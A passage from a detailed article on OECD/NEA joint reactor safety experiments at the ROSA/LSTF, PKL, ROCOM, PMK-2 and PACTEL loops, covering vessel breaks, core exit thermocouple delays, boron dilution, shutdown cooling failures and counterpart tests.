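- a large break, with attention to how steam condenses on emergency water in the cold legs and how this affects the pressure in the containment
- a small break in which operators respond to a symptom, such as a high temperature, without first having to work out what kind of accident they face

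The first two came from discoveries at American plants. In 2002, inspectors found that the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse had thinned. A control rod nozzle that cracked all the way around could shoot out of the lid and leave a hole. In 2003, staff at South Texas Project Unit 1 found residue containing boron, which plants dissolve in their cooling water, around two instrument nozzles at the bottom of the vessel. Experimenters had hardly studied breaks in either place, especially with operators trying to recover the plant.

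The members combined the fourth candidate with the first two, so that both vessel-break tests would also test accident management. The large-break question made a third test. OECD/NEA's web page *Rig-of-safety Assessment (ROSA) Project* lists only the two vessel breaks as open tests.

JAEA ran the vessel-break tests early in the project. It circulated its advance calculations for them in September and November 2005 and had sent members a first report on each test by mid-March 2006. Test 6-3 needed one of the new pipes and was run much later.

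For Test 6-2, the members chose a break of 0.1 percent, equivalent to losing one instrument nozzle, or a hole about 2 cm across in the plant. For the operators' response, they chose to open the valves of only one of the two steam generators, 30 minutes after the emergency injection signal, because the uneven circulation would be a demanding test of the codes. The test may therefore be a better guide to the accuracy of a code than to what operators would really do.

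The loop with the open valves cooled the core well until gas from the accumulators entered its steam generator. The pressure then fell too slowly for the low-pressure pumps to start, and the core began to dry out. When the pumps finally started, they cooled most of the rods, but the resulting steam raised the pressure again and stopped the flow. The rods heated up a second time, and the protection system cut the power.

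Test 6-3 examined steam condensation in the cold leg, which Japanese safety analyses ignore. This simplification is deliberately pessimistic, because it overestimates how much steam reaches the containment. JAEA blew steam through a pipe at 20 to 50 metres a second and sprayed in water at 37 °C. The steam and water reached almost the same temperature within about 35 cm, and the amount of steam that condensed rose in proportion to the water injected. A realistic calculation of containment pressure can use these figures.

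### Test 6-1: a late warning from the core exit thermocouples

Test 6-1 was the project's first experiment (Suzuki, Takeda and Nakamura, 2009). Its 1.9 percent break matched the hole that one whole control rod nozzle would leave, which would be almost 10 cm wide in the plant. The members assumed that the plant had lost all high-pressure injection and its outside power supply, but that pumps still supplied the steam generators with water.

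The operators' instructions depended on core exit temperature, which plants measure with thermocouples above the core. At a given pressure, boiling water and the steam in contact with it stay at a fixed temperature. If the thermocouples read higher, the steam must have passed over dry, hot rods. In the test, both steam generators' relief valves would open fully when the reading reached 350 °C, the criterion for Japanese plants. According to JAEA, the pressure then had to fall below 45 bar before the accumulators could inject water, and below 12 bar before the low-pressure pumps could.

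The accident developed as follows:

1. Water escaped through the hole at the top of the vessel. More water rose from the space above the core through the guide tubes, which hold the control rods, and fed the leak.
2. When the water level dropped below the openings at the bottom of the guide tubes, steam entered them instead. The break began to release steam, and the primary pressure fell quickly.
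3. The primary pressure dropped below the secondary pressure at almost the same time as the core began to uncover. The steam generators were now hotter than the steam from the core, so no steam condensed in their tubes and no water ran back.
4. The rods began to overheat, but the core exit thermocouples were slow to react. The valves opened more than 230 seconds after the rod temperature had started to climb.
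5. The valves had little effect at first. The secondary pressure had to fall below the primary pressure before the steam generators could cool the core again.
6. The rods became so hot that the protection system reduced the heater power. The accumulators and then the low-pressure pumps later restored cooling.

JAEA's *Reactor Instruments to Prevent PWR Severe Accident* reports that the thermocouples did not register any overheated steam until 70 seconds after overheating had begun in the core. The reading took the remaining 160 seconds or so of the delay to climb to 350 °C. According to OECD/NEA's *Core Exit Temperature (CET) Effectiveness in Accident Management of Nuclear Power Reactor* (2010), the rod temperature was rising faster than the thermocouples indicated, so the reading increasingly understated the danger.

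The way steam flowed out of the core caused much of the delay. The steam moved towards the eight guide tubes on its way to the break, so temperatures varied widely across the core exit. Cooler steam from the core's edges mixed with hot steam from the middle, and the cold metal above the core absorbed some of the heat.

Plants in many countries use core exit temperature as a signal to start accident management, and the test exposed two problems with it. First, the signal came late. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but could not remove its first 70 seconds, when the thermocouples showed nothing unusual. Second, a late response may not work for some time, because the primary pressure has already fallen below the steam generator pressure. The same measure had worked in Test 5-1, but the operators there started it at a set time rather than at a temperature reading, and the break was smaller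 and in a different place.

A real core might have become much hotter than the one in the test, because the facility's protection system cut the power. Analysts at the Technical University of Madrid simulated the accident without this protection and found that the cladding might exceed 1,200 °C, a common regulatory limit. They also studied whether vessel water-level instruments could give operators a better signal.

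However, the members had assumed that every high-pressure pump failed, and a break at the top of the vessel may draw steam past the thermocouples in an unusual way. But *Reliability of core exit thermocouple for accident management action* reports that other experiments at the same loop also showed some delay, both in small breaks and in other disturbances.

An NEA working group discussed the result in September 2007 and set up a task group on it. According to OECD/NEA's *The 1st Technical Meeting of the WGAMA Task Group* (2008), the task group met in Budapest in April 2008 to compare how members' countries used core exit temperature, what experimental data existed and how much thermocouple position mattered. They concluded that the delay depends on the three-dimensional flow of steam in the core, which may differ between a narrow test loop and a full-size reactor. Researchers therefore repeated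 the experiment in both LSTF and PKL during ROSA-2. *Core Exit Temperature Response during an SBLOCA Event in the Ascó NPP* (Freixa, Martínez-Quiroga and Reventós, 2018) later examined the question for a small break at a Spanish plant.

### What the members' calculations showed

In the first ROSA project, only JAEA calculated the tests in advance, partly because there was little time before each one. For most of the accident tests it used an old version of RELAP5, an American system code that its analysts knew well. Many of these predictions disagreed with the measurements. In Test 6-1, the break began to release steam much earlier than predicted, so the core uncovered and heated up sooner than JAEA had expected. NEA attributes the error partly to the settings for flow through the break and partly to how the analysts had represented the guide tubes.

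Other members calculated Test 6-1 after seeing the data, and their results agreed well with the experiment. To find out how they had achieved this, JAEA sent all members a questionnaire in January 2007, explaining that specialists often leave details out of their presentations because they regard them as common knowledge. Five organisations had replied by the end of June.

| Organisation | Code | Main analyst | Time spent | Discharge coefficient |
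|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRS, Germany | ATHLET | Several years' experience | Two people for a month | 1.0 for water, 0.9 for steam |
| VTT, Finland | APROS | Student, no experience | 600 hours | 0.86 |
| AVN, Belgium | CATHARE | Ten years' experience | Three weeks | None reported |
| Technical University of Madrid, Spain | TRACE | Student, one year's experience | One year, including building a new model | Default, not yet adjusted |
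| JAEA, Japan | RELAP5 | Several years' experience | More than a month | 0.61 for water, 0.84 for steam |

A code calculates the greatest flow that could theoretically pass through a break of a given size, and the analyst multiplies this by a correction called the discharge coefficient. For water passing through the same break, GRS used 1.0 and JAEA 0.61. Their codes start from different formulas, so the coefficients correct for different errors, and an analyst cannot transfer a coefficient from one code to the other.

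JAEA also reduced the drag between steam and water to a tenth of the code's normal value in the core and in the space under the vessel lid. GRS replaced its formula for drag above the core, which was meant for bundles of rods, with one meant for pipes, and named this as one of the main reasons for its good result. The organisations intended to use largely the same models for real reactors. NEA could not establish from the replies how well the adjustments would apply to a full-size plant.

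The good agreement therefore shows only that a skilled analyst who has seen the data can make each code reproduce the accident, and that the outcome depends heavily on the flow through the break. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland got good results with TRACE's default coefficients, including for the highest rod temperature, and better ones after adjusting the coefficient for steam. PSI also found that adding a leak inside the vessel, equal to 1 percent of the core flow, greatly improved the calculated water levels in the cold legs and downcomer.

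Tuning could not fix every problem. In many tests, water flowed forwards in some steam generator tubes, backwards in others and not at all in the rest. Analysts could not reproduce this variety even when they modelled nine groups of tubes separately, and they calculated too much natural circulation. Gas from the accumulators hinders condensation, and most codes could not accurately predict by how much. The fluid-dynamics calculations of Test 1-1, which came from three countries, matched the temperatures near the downcomer quite well, but not those close to the nozzle where the cold water entered.

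### ROSA-2 and the intermediate break

JAEA also warned in its questionnaire reply that it had checked its model of flow through the break only against breaks smaller than 2.5 percent, and it did not consider that sufficient for larger ones. The largest primary-circuit break simulated at LSTF by the end of the first project was 10 percent.

The second project, ROSA-2, addressed this gap. Its two main groups of tests covered intermediate breaks and steam generator tube ruptures. In a tube rupture, radioactive water leaks from the primary side into the secondary side and may escape through the steam valves. According to OECD/NEA, the members planned six tests and repurposed one after discussion. OECD/NEA's *CSNI2021 ROSA-2* (2014), the catalogue entry for the project's data, lists seven experiments.

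The sources also differ on membership and dates. For the first project, the final report counts 14 countries and the web page lists 13. For ROSA-2, the web page lists 14, including the Netherlands, and the catalogue lists 13 without it. Both say ROSA-2 ended on 31 March 2013, but the title of the project's final report gives 2009–2012, which fits the October 2012 date in NEA's review of joint projects.

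Interest in intermediate breaks came from studies of how pipes fail. Freixa, Kim and Manera (2011), in *Post-Test Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis of Two Intermediate LOCA Tests at the ROSA Facility*, explain that small pipes are more likely to rupture completely than large ones. The pipes that connect to the main circuit, such as those for emergency water, are therefore more likely to rupture completely than the hot or cold leg. Breaks in these pipes are between the small and large breaks in size, and earlier research had concentrated on those two.

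Freixa and colleagues, who worked at PSI, add that in 2005 the NRC defined intermediate breaks as a design-basis event, meaning one that a plant must be able to withstand under the regulator's strict rules. The 2005 text was a proposed rule that offered plant owners an alternative to the existing requirements. Owners would still have had to meet the strict rules for breaks up to about the size of the largest connecting pipe, but could have analysed larger ones with more realistic assumptions. An intermediate break could then have become the accident that limits how much power a plant may produce. Regulators and owners would have needed codes they could trust for such breaks, but there were few experiments to check them against.

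JAEA ran two intermediate-break tests for ROSA-2 in 2010. Test 2 simulated a 17 percent break in the cold leg, equivalent to a hole about 29 cm across in the plant. According to the NRC, the experimenters assumed, among other failures, that part of the high-pressure and low-pressure injection was unavailable. *Data Report of ROSA/LSTF Experiment IB-HL-01* (Takeda, 2023) covers another experiment at the loop, a 17 percent break in the hot leg with no high-pressure injection.

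Freixa and colleagues analysed Tests 1 and 2 with TRACE, using the model of the loop that PSI had tried out on Tests 6-1 and 6-2. They paid particular attention to places where fast-rising steam can stop water from draining back, such as the top of the core and, in Test 2, the entrance to the steam generators. To estimate the uncertainty of their results, they ran the code 100 times for each test, each time choosing 17 uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. For example, the decay heat varied by up to 8 percent either way, and the water in the accumulators by up to 10 percent.

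The number of runs follows from a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Suppose an analyst wants a value that at least 95 percent of all possible results would stay below. The chance that *N* random runs all fall short of the true 95 percent mark is 0.95^*N*. For 59 runs this is 4.8 percent, so the highest of the 59 results lies above the mark with slightly more than 95 percent confidence. One extreme run can distort the highest result, so some analysts use the second highest. The chance that fewer than two runs lie above the mark must then be 5 percent or less:

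0.95^*N* + *N* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*N* − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93, however many inputs are uncertain, so an analyst needs no more runs to vary 17 inputs than to vary two.

Two versions of TRACE reproduced both tests qualitatively, and most of the important measurements fell within the calculated uncertainty bands, but Freixa and colleagues found deficiencies in both versions that developers needed to correct. The bands allowed for a wide range of flows through the break, with the discharge coefficient varying from 0.7 to 1.1 in Test 1 and from 0.8 to 1.2 in Test 2. A measurement can fall within such a band even if the central calculation is inaccurate.

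These calculations were made after the tests, but the ROSA-2 data also include blind calculations for Tests 1, 2, 5 and 7. Anyone with access can therefore compare analysts' predictions with the calculations they made after seeing the results. In the first project, this was possible only for JAEA's own predictions. In a report published by the NRC, analysts also applied Test 2's 17 percent break and equipment failures to a TRACE model of a standard reactor with three cooling loops.

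## PKL in Germany, 2001–2020

The company that owns PKL also designs and sells reactors. Siemens/KWU built the loop in the 1970s, modelled on its own plants. The loop later passed with the reactor business to Framatome ANP, which became AREVA NP and is now Framatome. The hosts in Japan and Korea are public research institutes.

Framatome and its predecessors had outside funding for the PKL research. According to Framatome ANP's *Final Report of the PKL Experimental Program within the OECD/SETH Project* (2004), the German research ministry sponsored the tests of 1977 to 1986. From 1986 to 1999 the German utilities shared the cost with the federal government, and the Gösgen plant in Switzerland and the Trillo plant in Spain joined them in 1995.

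When the NEA's expert group looked for loops worth saving, it judged the staff as well as the equipment, including how well they used their results to check codes. In 1998 it gave integral loops top priority, on condition that the owners proposed tests of "unquestionable scientific interest". Owners offered programmes with schedules and budgets, and the NEA secretariat helped to turn the offers for PKL and PANDA into the SETH project, which began in April 2001. The PKL part covered water without boron after a small break and a cooling failure while the plant is shut down. Framatome had already run the first test of the series under the German national programme.

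### Water without boron

A plant's cooling water contains dissolved boric acid. The boron in it absorbs neutrons, which helps the control rods keep the chain reaction stopped after an accident. A small break can separate the boron from part of the water.

At high pressure, the break may release more water than the emergency pumps replace. Circulation then stops, and only reflux condensation cools the core. The steam carries almost no boron, so the condensate in the steam generator tubes is nearly pure water. Some of it runs back to the core, and the rest drains into the loop seals, the low bends in the pipes ahead of the reactor coolant pumps, where it slowly displaces the borated water. At the start of two PKL tests, the water in the loop seals contained less than 50 parts per million (ppm) of boron, while the water leaving the core contained 3,500 to 4,250 ppm.

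As the pressure drops, the pumps deliver more water than the break releases, and the circuit refills. Natural circulation restarts and can carry the slug of nearly pure water into the reactor vessel. If the slug reached the core without mixing, the chain reaction could start again, in the worst case with a surge of power. The danger depends on the size of the slug, how much it mixes along the way, how fast the water flows and whether slugs from several loops arrive together.

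Researchers elsewhere had mostly studied how a restarted pump drives an already formed slug into the vessel, using salt or a temperature difference in place of boron. At PKL, Framatome could follow the slug from the time it formed and use real boric acid, once trials had shown that the acid did not harm the loop. To measure the boron, Framatome strapped a neutron source to one side of a pipe and two counters to the other. The more boron the water contained, the fewer neutrons reached the counters. Technicians also drew water samples to check the readings.

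The test conditions were deliberately pessimistic. In E2.2, the operators formed about 800 kg of condensate before the test began, although calculations for a full-size plant gave 35 tonnes, equivalent to 240 kg at PKL's scale. Each test started at about 40 bar, and the emergency water contained 2,200 ppm of boron.

| Test | Break, at plant size | Emergency water into | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
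| E1.1 (national programme) | 40 cm², hot leg | all four cold legs | Boron at the vessel inlet fell to 200–250 ppm below the level in the emergency water |
| E2.1 | 40 cm², hot leg | all four hot legs | Boron at the vessel inlet fell to 1,700 ppm |
| E2.2 | 32 cm², cold leg | two cold legs | Boron at the vessel inlet fell to 350 ppm, give or take 100 |
| E2.3 | 50 cm², hot leg | two hot legs | Only 35–40 kg of dilute water collected in each loop without emergency water |

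E2.2 was the most serious case. The dilute slugs came from the two loops that received no emergency water, and circulation restarted in one about 160 seconds before it did in the other. In each loop, the boron concentration stayed below 1,000 ppm for about a minute and below 500 ppm for about half a minute. Altogether, 88 kg of water at or below 1,000 ppm entered the vessel, including 37 kg at or below 500 ppm. These masses correspond to about 13 tonnes and 5 tonnes in a plant, based on PKL's volume factor of 145.

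The slugs were much smaller than codes had predicted. Once condensate had filled the loop seal and part of the steam generator outlet, water spilled over from the inlet side, carrying boron. Circulation also started at different times in different tubes within a steam generator, which mixed the water further. Even in tests E1.1 and E2.1, where conditions in all four loops were kept as similar as possible, the slugs arrived at different times.

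Framatome ANP concluded that conditions were more favourable than the worst-case assumptions analysts had used until then, and expected better codes to remove excessive safety margins from plant procedures. The report's chapter on interpretation, to which Andrea Bucalossi of the Belgian safety organisation AVN contributed heavily, was more cautious. PKL measured boron where the water enters the vessel, and its lower downcomer consists of two pipes, so it could not show how much the slug mixes on its way to the core. Fluid-dynamics calculations suggested that a warm slug might float above the cold emergency water instead of mixing with it. Most members' codes also mispredicted the timing or order of the restart. The chapter therefore recommended no general change in plant procedures, beyond keeping reflux condensation brief and perhaps checking that a loop is circulating before stopping its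 emergency pump.

Framatome's team proposed further tests with other cooling and injection rates, because plants differ from country to country. PKL-1 (2004–2007) addressed this. NEA's *Primary Coolant Loop Test Facility (PKL) Project* states that the tests covered different plant configurations, especially those that seemed most dangerous, and possible remedies. In F1.1, for example, a small cold-leg break occurred with neither accumulators nor low-pressure pumps available. NEA's *Solving Thermal Hydraulic Safety Issues for Current and New Pressurised Water Reactor* (2018), the final report on the next phase, states that by the end of PKL-1 the members understood all the questions of interest about how the circuit behaves in this accident. An analyst still needs a separate study of mixing in the vessel to decide whether a particular core could restart.

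### Losing the cooling during shutdown

Before refuelling, operators cool the plant to about 60 °C at atmospheric pressure and lower the water until the main pipes are three-quarters full, with nitrogen filling the space above. A residual heat removal system draws water from the hot legs, cools it and pumps it back. If that system fails, there is little water to absorb the decay heat. Risk studies found that such accidents contribute much more to the likelihood of core damage than engineers had expected.

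German operating manuals require at least one steam generator to stand ready as a substitute. Test E3.1, the last in SETH, examined whether it would work with the circuit closed and nitrogen inside. Two steam generators contained water on the secondary side, but the operators used only one as a controlled heat sink, at 2 bar. The accident developed as follows:

1. Steam formed in the core after about 12 minutes. It condensed low in the steam generator tubes, while columns of cold water and trapped nitrogen blocked the tubes above.
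2. The pressure rose and pushed the water columns higher, until water spilled over the top of some short tubes and drove out their nitrogen.
3. These few open tubes then removed enough heat to hold the pressure at about 5 bar.
4. The spilled water was mostly condensate. Boron fell slowly in the loop seal, the cold leg and the downcomer, and rose in the core.
5. About nine hours after the failure, the operators injected water from the accumulators. Steady circulation began and carried dilute water from the downcomer into the core.

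The steam generator thus provided cooling but also diluted the boron. Early injection would have avoided much of this dilution. Even a pressure of 5 bar may be too high for a plant under maintenance, because it could break the temporary plugs that workers fit in the pipes and cause a leak. The members' codes reproduced the sequence only when analysts divided each steam generator's tubes into three groups instead of treating them as one.

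PKL-1 varied the starting conditions, including the temperature of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure in the circuit. A cold pressuriser takes in more of the water that the rising pressure displaces, which leaves less for the steam generator. Depending on how much water was there, the tests produced three patterns:

- **All tubes blocked:** The pressure is relatively high, but no water crosses to the cold side, so no dilution occurs.
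- **Short tubes spilling now and then:** The pressure settles at 4 to 5 bar, and dilute water collects in the loop seal.
- **Short tubes flowing continuously:** The flow carries borated water over with the condensate and prevents dilution.

The first subject of PKL-2 was the transitions between these patterns, which were still unclear. In test series G1, the operators blocked off the unused loops, set the heaters to match the decay heat a day after shutdown, and added or drained water in steps, waiting each time for the pressure to settle. The first tests used one steam generator and a later one used two. The core stayed cool in every test without operator action. With two steam generators, the water spread between them, the pressure settled at a lower level, and the spilling that causes dilution did not occur.

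In 2016–2020, PKL-4 repeated the accident for a three-loop plant by isolating one of PKL's four loops. NEA (2024), the summary report on that phase, confirmed that one steam generator can remove the heat, whatever its pressure. The team measured no continuous dilution with the steam generator at 5 bar instead of 2, but could not rule it out. It could rule out continuous dilution in PKL when at least two steam generators were in use. The practical advice is therefore to keep a second steam generator ready during shutdown, which also gives operators more time to restart the normal cooling system.

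If the circuit is open, for instance because workers have removed a cover, this remedy may fail, since steam escapes instead of building up the pressure that clears the tubes. In a plant of PKL's reference size, decay heat of 0.6 percent is about 22 MW, enough to boil off roughly 35 tonnes of water an hour. Operators have to replace that water. PKL-1 included open-circuit tests that compared ways of injecting water to prevent fuel damage and gain time. PKL-3 (2012–2016) ran another open-circuit test and compared it with the closed-circuit results. NEA's public summaries give only the aims of these tests.

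### What each phase left for the next

PKL-2 could address more subjects because the boron question after small breaks was largely settled. Its eight experiments covered seven subjects, several of which reappeared in later phases.

| PKL-2 subject | Finding | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| G1: shutdown cooling with nitrogen present | Two steam generators prevent the spilling that dilutes boron | PKL-4, test i3.1 |
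| G2: cooling a plant with two of its four steam generators isolated and dry | Steady cooling at 50 °C an hour stops circulation in their loops; cooling in steps keeps it going | PKL-3, under other conditions |
| G3: break in a steam pipe | Water entering the vessel from the affected loop cooled from 240 °C to 150 °C | Mixing tests at ROCOM |
| G4: reflux condensation with little water on the secondary side | The core stayed cool with 0.25 m of water instead of the normal 12.2 m | – |
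| G5: build-up of boron in the core after a large break | The build-up was slow | PKL-3, test H5.1; PKL-4, test i5.1 |
| G6: steam bubble under the vessel lid | The bubble stopped about 0.5 m above the main pipes | PKL-4, test i4.1 |
| G7: small hot-leg break without high-pressure pumps | Opening the steam generator valves restored cooling | PKL-3, test H1.2; PKL-4, test i2.1 |

G5 covered boron build-up, the reverse of dilution. After a large cold-leg break, the core may boil for hours, and the steam leaves the boron behind. At about 66,000 ppm, crystals begin to form and could obstruct cooling. Analysts had feared that high pressure above the core would push the core's water level down, leaving little water to take up the boron. Framatome could not produce this state in PKL, even after blocking flow paths to encourage it. More water mixed with the water in the core than analysts had assumed,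 so the concentration rose slowly. H5.1 in PKL-3 confirmed that water beside and below the core takes part in the mixing. In i5.1, the team closed the gap beside the core and still expected no crystals within several hours. Operators therefore have time to switch the injection to the hot legs, which flushes the boron out.

PKL-3 also turned to accidents beyond those that plants must be designed to withstand, such as a complete loss of power, or a break combined with failed safety systems. Its tests started accident management very late to find out how much margin remained. NEA puts the phase's budget at EUR 4.58 million and that of PKL-4 at EUR 4.78 million, or about EUR 600,000 for each of PKL-4's eight experiments. Those eight consisted of 14 runs:

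| Test | Question | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1.1 | What determines how fast water cools a hot core after the largest cold-leg break? | Refilled the core repeatedly, changing one condition at a time | Stopped pumps resist the steam, so pressure builds up in the core and affects how the cooling spreads |
| i2.1 | Does accident management work in a 1% hot-leg break if nitrogen enters the circuit? | Opened the steam generator valves when the cladding reached 400 °C | The accumulators restored cooling, but nitrogen then slowed the fall in pressure and hindered the low-pressure pumps |
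| i2.2 | Where does the core overheat in an intermediate cold-leg break? | Ran breaks of 13% and 17% with reduced emergency injection | Overheating occurs around the point where the flow stalls; break size and resistance in the circuit mostly decide where that is |
| i3.1 | Can a three-loop plant survive a cooling failure during shutdown? | Held the working steam generator at 2 bar, then at 5 bar | One steam generator removes the heat; a second prevents dilution |
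| i4.1 | How does steam collect in a newer type of reactor vessel? | Cooled the loop without pumps after fitting new vessel internals | Two separate bubbles can form, one above and one below a plate in the upper vessel |
| i4.2 | Can operators cool a plant that has lost all AC power through one steam generator? | Lowered its pressure partly and fed it with a pump that a passive device switched on and off | Cooling was reliable under the test conditions |
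| i5.1 | Can boron crystallise if the vessel mixes poorly? | Closed the gap beside the core | Not expected within several hours |
| i6.1 | What helps if tubes break in three of four steam generators? | Lowered the pressure in the intact one, then fed a damaged one | The leak reversed and the core stayed cool, but boron in the core became diluted |

Two of these tests, i2.1 and i2.2, repeated accidents that JAEA had simulated at LSTF. Members also made blind predictions of i2.2. ETHARINUS, the next project at PKL, took up the questions still open in 2020.

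### Smaller loops in Hungary, Finland and Germany

From PKL-2 onwards, the projects included tests at three smaller facilities, each of which could help answer questions that PKL alone could not.

**ROCOM**, at the Helmholtz research centre in Dresden-Rossendorf, is a one-fifth scale model of a German reactor vessel and its four loops. The vessel is transparent acrylic, and the water is at room temperature. Grids of fine wires inside measure the water's electrical conductivity up to 1,000 times a second, so researchers can follow a marked stream through the vessel.

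The G3 steam pipe break test shows how PKL and ROCOM worked together. A broken steam pipe makes one steam generator boil violently and sends a stream of very cold water into the vessel. Cold water slows neutrons better, so if the stream reached one part of the core unmixed, the chain reaction could restart there. PKL supplied the flow rates and temperatures at the four vessel inlets. The ROCOM team reproduced these conditions, using a denser sugar solution in place of cold water, and ran each test five times to average out random swirls. The cold stream entered the downcomer as a stripe but mixed on the way down, and no distinct cold sector appeared at the core inlet. Data passed only from PKL to ROCOM, so the tests did not capture how mixing in the vessel would affect the rest of the circuit in a plant.

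PMK-2, in Budapest, represents the Soviet-designed VVER-440 reactors at the Hungarian plant Paks. These reactors have horizontal steam generators, which also cool the core during shutdown because there is no separate system for it. PMK-2 has 1/2070 of the plant's volume, 19 heater rods and one loop instead of six. For PKL-2, the Hungarian team drained the circuit in stages until circulation broke down, then refilled it. They found that operators who lose too much water should close all the vents before refilling and release the trapped air only after circulation has resumed.

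PMK-2's single loop limits what it can show. In another test, nitrogen from the pressuriser collected in the only steam generator, whereas in the plant it would probably impair one of six. The NEA considers the result pessimistic but useful for checking codes. In PKL-4, the Hungarian team compared 17 percent breaks in the cold and hot legs. Late low-pressure injection rescued the core after the cold-leg break but failed after the hot-leg break, and the protection system had to cut the power.

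For PKL-4, **PWR PACTEL**, a facility at LUT University in Lappeenranta, Finland, tested whether nitrogen from empty accumulators pushes down on the water in the downcomer like a piston and briefly raises the level in the core, as some earlier experiments had suggested. The Finnish team ran one test without nitrogen and two with it, and moved the break away from the vessel so that the gas could not escape as easily as in its own earlier tests. The tests showed no piston effect, and nitrogen delayed core heat-up only when it replaced enough of the water flowing out of the break.

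These contributions gave members with other kinds of reactor a reason to stay in a project built around a German design. They also let each host do the work its machine was suited to, so none had to build a second PKL.

### A reactor vendor as host

Framatome's position had more effect on which plants the results fit best than on what the tests found. For example, NEA cautioned that the boron build-up findings transfer without major distortion only to the German KONVOI design. Other results need more analysis before a plant elsewhere can use them. Any national loop has this bias. LSTF and ATLAS also copy plants in their own countries.

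PKL-4 is closer to the company's commercial interests. Framatome replaced the internals of PKL's vessel to represent the EPR, a reactor it sells. The phase also included i4.2, in which a passive device proved reliable, a result that benefits a reactor designer. Still, Finland, France and China were all building or starting up EPRs at the time, and organisations from all three were members. The team can also put the old internals back.

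Several findings were inconvenient for a vendor. E3.1 revealed a boron problem in the shutdown state for which German manuals prescribed a standby steam generator. G2 showed that a steady cool-down, which most plants use, can stop circulation in some loops. In both SETH and PKL-2, members contributed to the chapter interpreting the data, and the SETH chapter was more cautious about relaxing safety margins than the vendor's conclusions. Regulators from the United States, Spain and Sweden took part throughout. PKL-4 also included rivals, with Rosatom joining alongside the Russian reactor designer Gidropress, and three Chinese organisations taking part. The public reports describe the tests that members approved, so we cannot tell from them whether Framatome kept any proposal off the agenda.

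The record on access is also mixed. The SETH report carries the marking "Handling: restrictive" and a ban on copying without the company's permission, but NEA now publishes it in full. Outsiders have to request the final reports of PKL-1 and PKL-3 from the Data Bank. NEA's public version of the PKL-2 report is dated January 2018, more than six years after the project ended, whereas its report on the first ROSA project appeared four years after that project ended. NEA also contributed to such delays. Its committee approved the PKL-4 summary in August 2021, eleven months after the project ended, but NEA did not publish it until June 2024.

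Members could publish their own analyses. The NRC issued a study in which analysts at the Technical University of Catalonia calculated two of the PKL-1 boron tests and correctly reproduced the formation of dilute slugs. In April 2022, it released another study, by the Polytechnic University of Valencia, on the G1 shutdown tests, which Framatome had run in 2008 (NRC, 2022).

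## The same accident run in more than one loop

In July 2011, according to the NRC, the PKL team simulated a small-break accident that JAEA also simulated at LSTF. This was a counterpart test, in which two or more facilities of different size or design simulate the same accident so that analysts can separate the behaviour of a reactor from the effects of a particular facility. Most counterpart tests in the joint projects have repeated LSTF experiments in PKL or ATLAS.

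### What a single loop distorts

Every small loop loses too much heat through its walls. A pipe of diameter *D* has a wall area of 4/*D* for each unit of volume, so a pipe one-twelfth as wide as the plant's has twelve times as much wall area per litre of water. The heaters supply roughly as much power per litre as a plant's fuel would, so a much larger share of that power is lost through the walls. NEA (2018), the summary report on the first ATLAS project, warns that heat loss makes a test milder than the accident it represents. Heat loss can also strongly affect calculations of long accidents, such as a complete loss of power.

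The steel walls also store heat and return it to the water when the pressure falls. A small loop has more steel per litre than a plant. In ATLAS, events run about 1.4 times as fast as in a plant, but heat still needs the same time to pass through a wall of a given thickness. PKL also cannot reach a plant's pressure.

An analyst who adjusts a code until it fits one loop may build that loop's peculiarities into the code. JAEA may have done this by reducing the setting for drag between steam and water in Test 6-1. If the same setting fails in a second loop with different distortions, it probably describes LSTF rather than the physics of steam and water.

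### A small break in LSTF and PKL

The 2011 comparison grew out of Test 6-1, in which the thermocouples above the core warned of overheating too late. The NEA task group that studied the problem recommended follow-up work in the ROSA and PKL projects. NEA's *Summary and Conclusions of the Joint PKL3-ATLAS Workshop on Analytical Activities* (2018) describes a counterpart test, run as Test 3 of ROSA-2 and test G7.1 of PKL-2, as an essential part of the members' response.

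Both tests simulated a 1.5 percent break in the hot leg, equivalent to a hole about 9 cm across in a plant. The high-pressure pumps and the system that automatically cools down the steam generators failed. The operators opened the steam generator valves when the core exit temperature reached 350 °C.

Both loops are built at full height, so velocities and times needed no conversion, and areas and power scale with volume. PKL's hole therefore needed about a third of the area of LSTF's (48/145). PKL's heaters supplied a constant 1.8 percent of scaled full power, or about 0.45 MW, plus extra power to make up for heat losses (Belaïd, Freixa and Zerkak, 2013, *Analysis of the Test OECD-PKL2 G7.1 with the Thermal-Hydraulic System Code TRACE*). JAEA also held the power constant in the part of its test common to both loops.

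Pressure was harder to match. The accident starts at about 155 bar in a plant and in LSTF, more than three times PKL's limit. JAEA therefore divided its experiment into three phases, which Carlos, Querol and colleagues (2016), in *Post-test analysis of the ROSA/LSTF and PKL counterpart tests*, describe:

1. **High pressure.** JAEA opened the break at full pressure. The rods began to heat up after about 27 minutes, and the hottest reached 477 °C. JAEA then injected water above the core and, a few minutes later, closed the break.
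2. **Conditioning.** JAEA refilled the circuit until the hot legs were half full, set the heaters to constant power and opened the steam generator valves for about two and a half minutes to lower the pressure.
3. **Low pressure.** With the circuit at about 45 bar, JAEA reopened the break and let the accident run again, this time with the operators' response.

PKL joined at the third phase. Its team spent more than an hour preparing the loop. They raised the pressure in the steam generators to about 45 bar and drained the primary circuit through the break until the water stood at the steam generator inlets. They then closed the break and waited for steady reflux condensation. They also lowered the secondary-side water level to match LSTF's, then reopened the break.

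The times below are in seconds after that reopening. The LSTF column comes from Carlos and colleagues and the PKL column from Belaïd and colleagues.

| Event | LSTF | PKL |
|---|---|---|
| Rods start to heat up (LSTF) or core starts to uncover (PKL) | 660 | 990 |
| Primary pressure falls below secondary pressure | 782 | 1,010 |
| Core exit temperature reaches 350 °C | 1,067 | 1,302 |
| Steam generator valves open | 1,071 | 1,317 |
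| Hottest rod reaches its peak | 1,090 | 1,389 |
| Accumulators start to inject | 1,177 | 1,483 |
| Low-pressure pumps start to inject | 1,680 | 1,866 |

The events came in the same order in both loops, and the operators' response worked in both. The rods stopped heating up soon after the valves opened, before the accumulators began to inject.

The thermocouples were also slow in both loops. In LSTF the reading reached 350 °C almost seven minutes after the rods had started to heat up, and in PKL more than five minutes after the core had started to uncover. The reading in PKL peaked 68 seconds after the hottest rod did. Belaïd and colleagues state that core exit readings always lag behind the rods and stay below the highest rod temperature. Late warnings like the one in Test 6-1 can therefore occur in other loops and with breaks in other places than the top of the vessel.

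### Why LSTF heated up first

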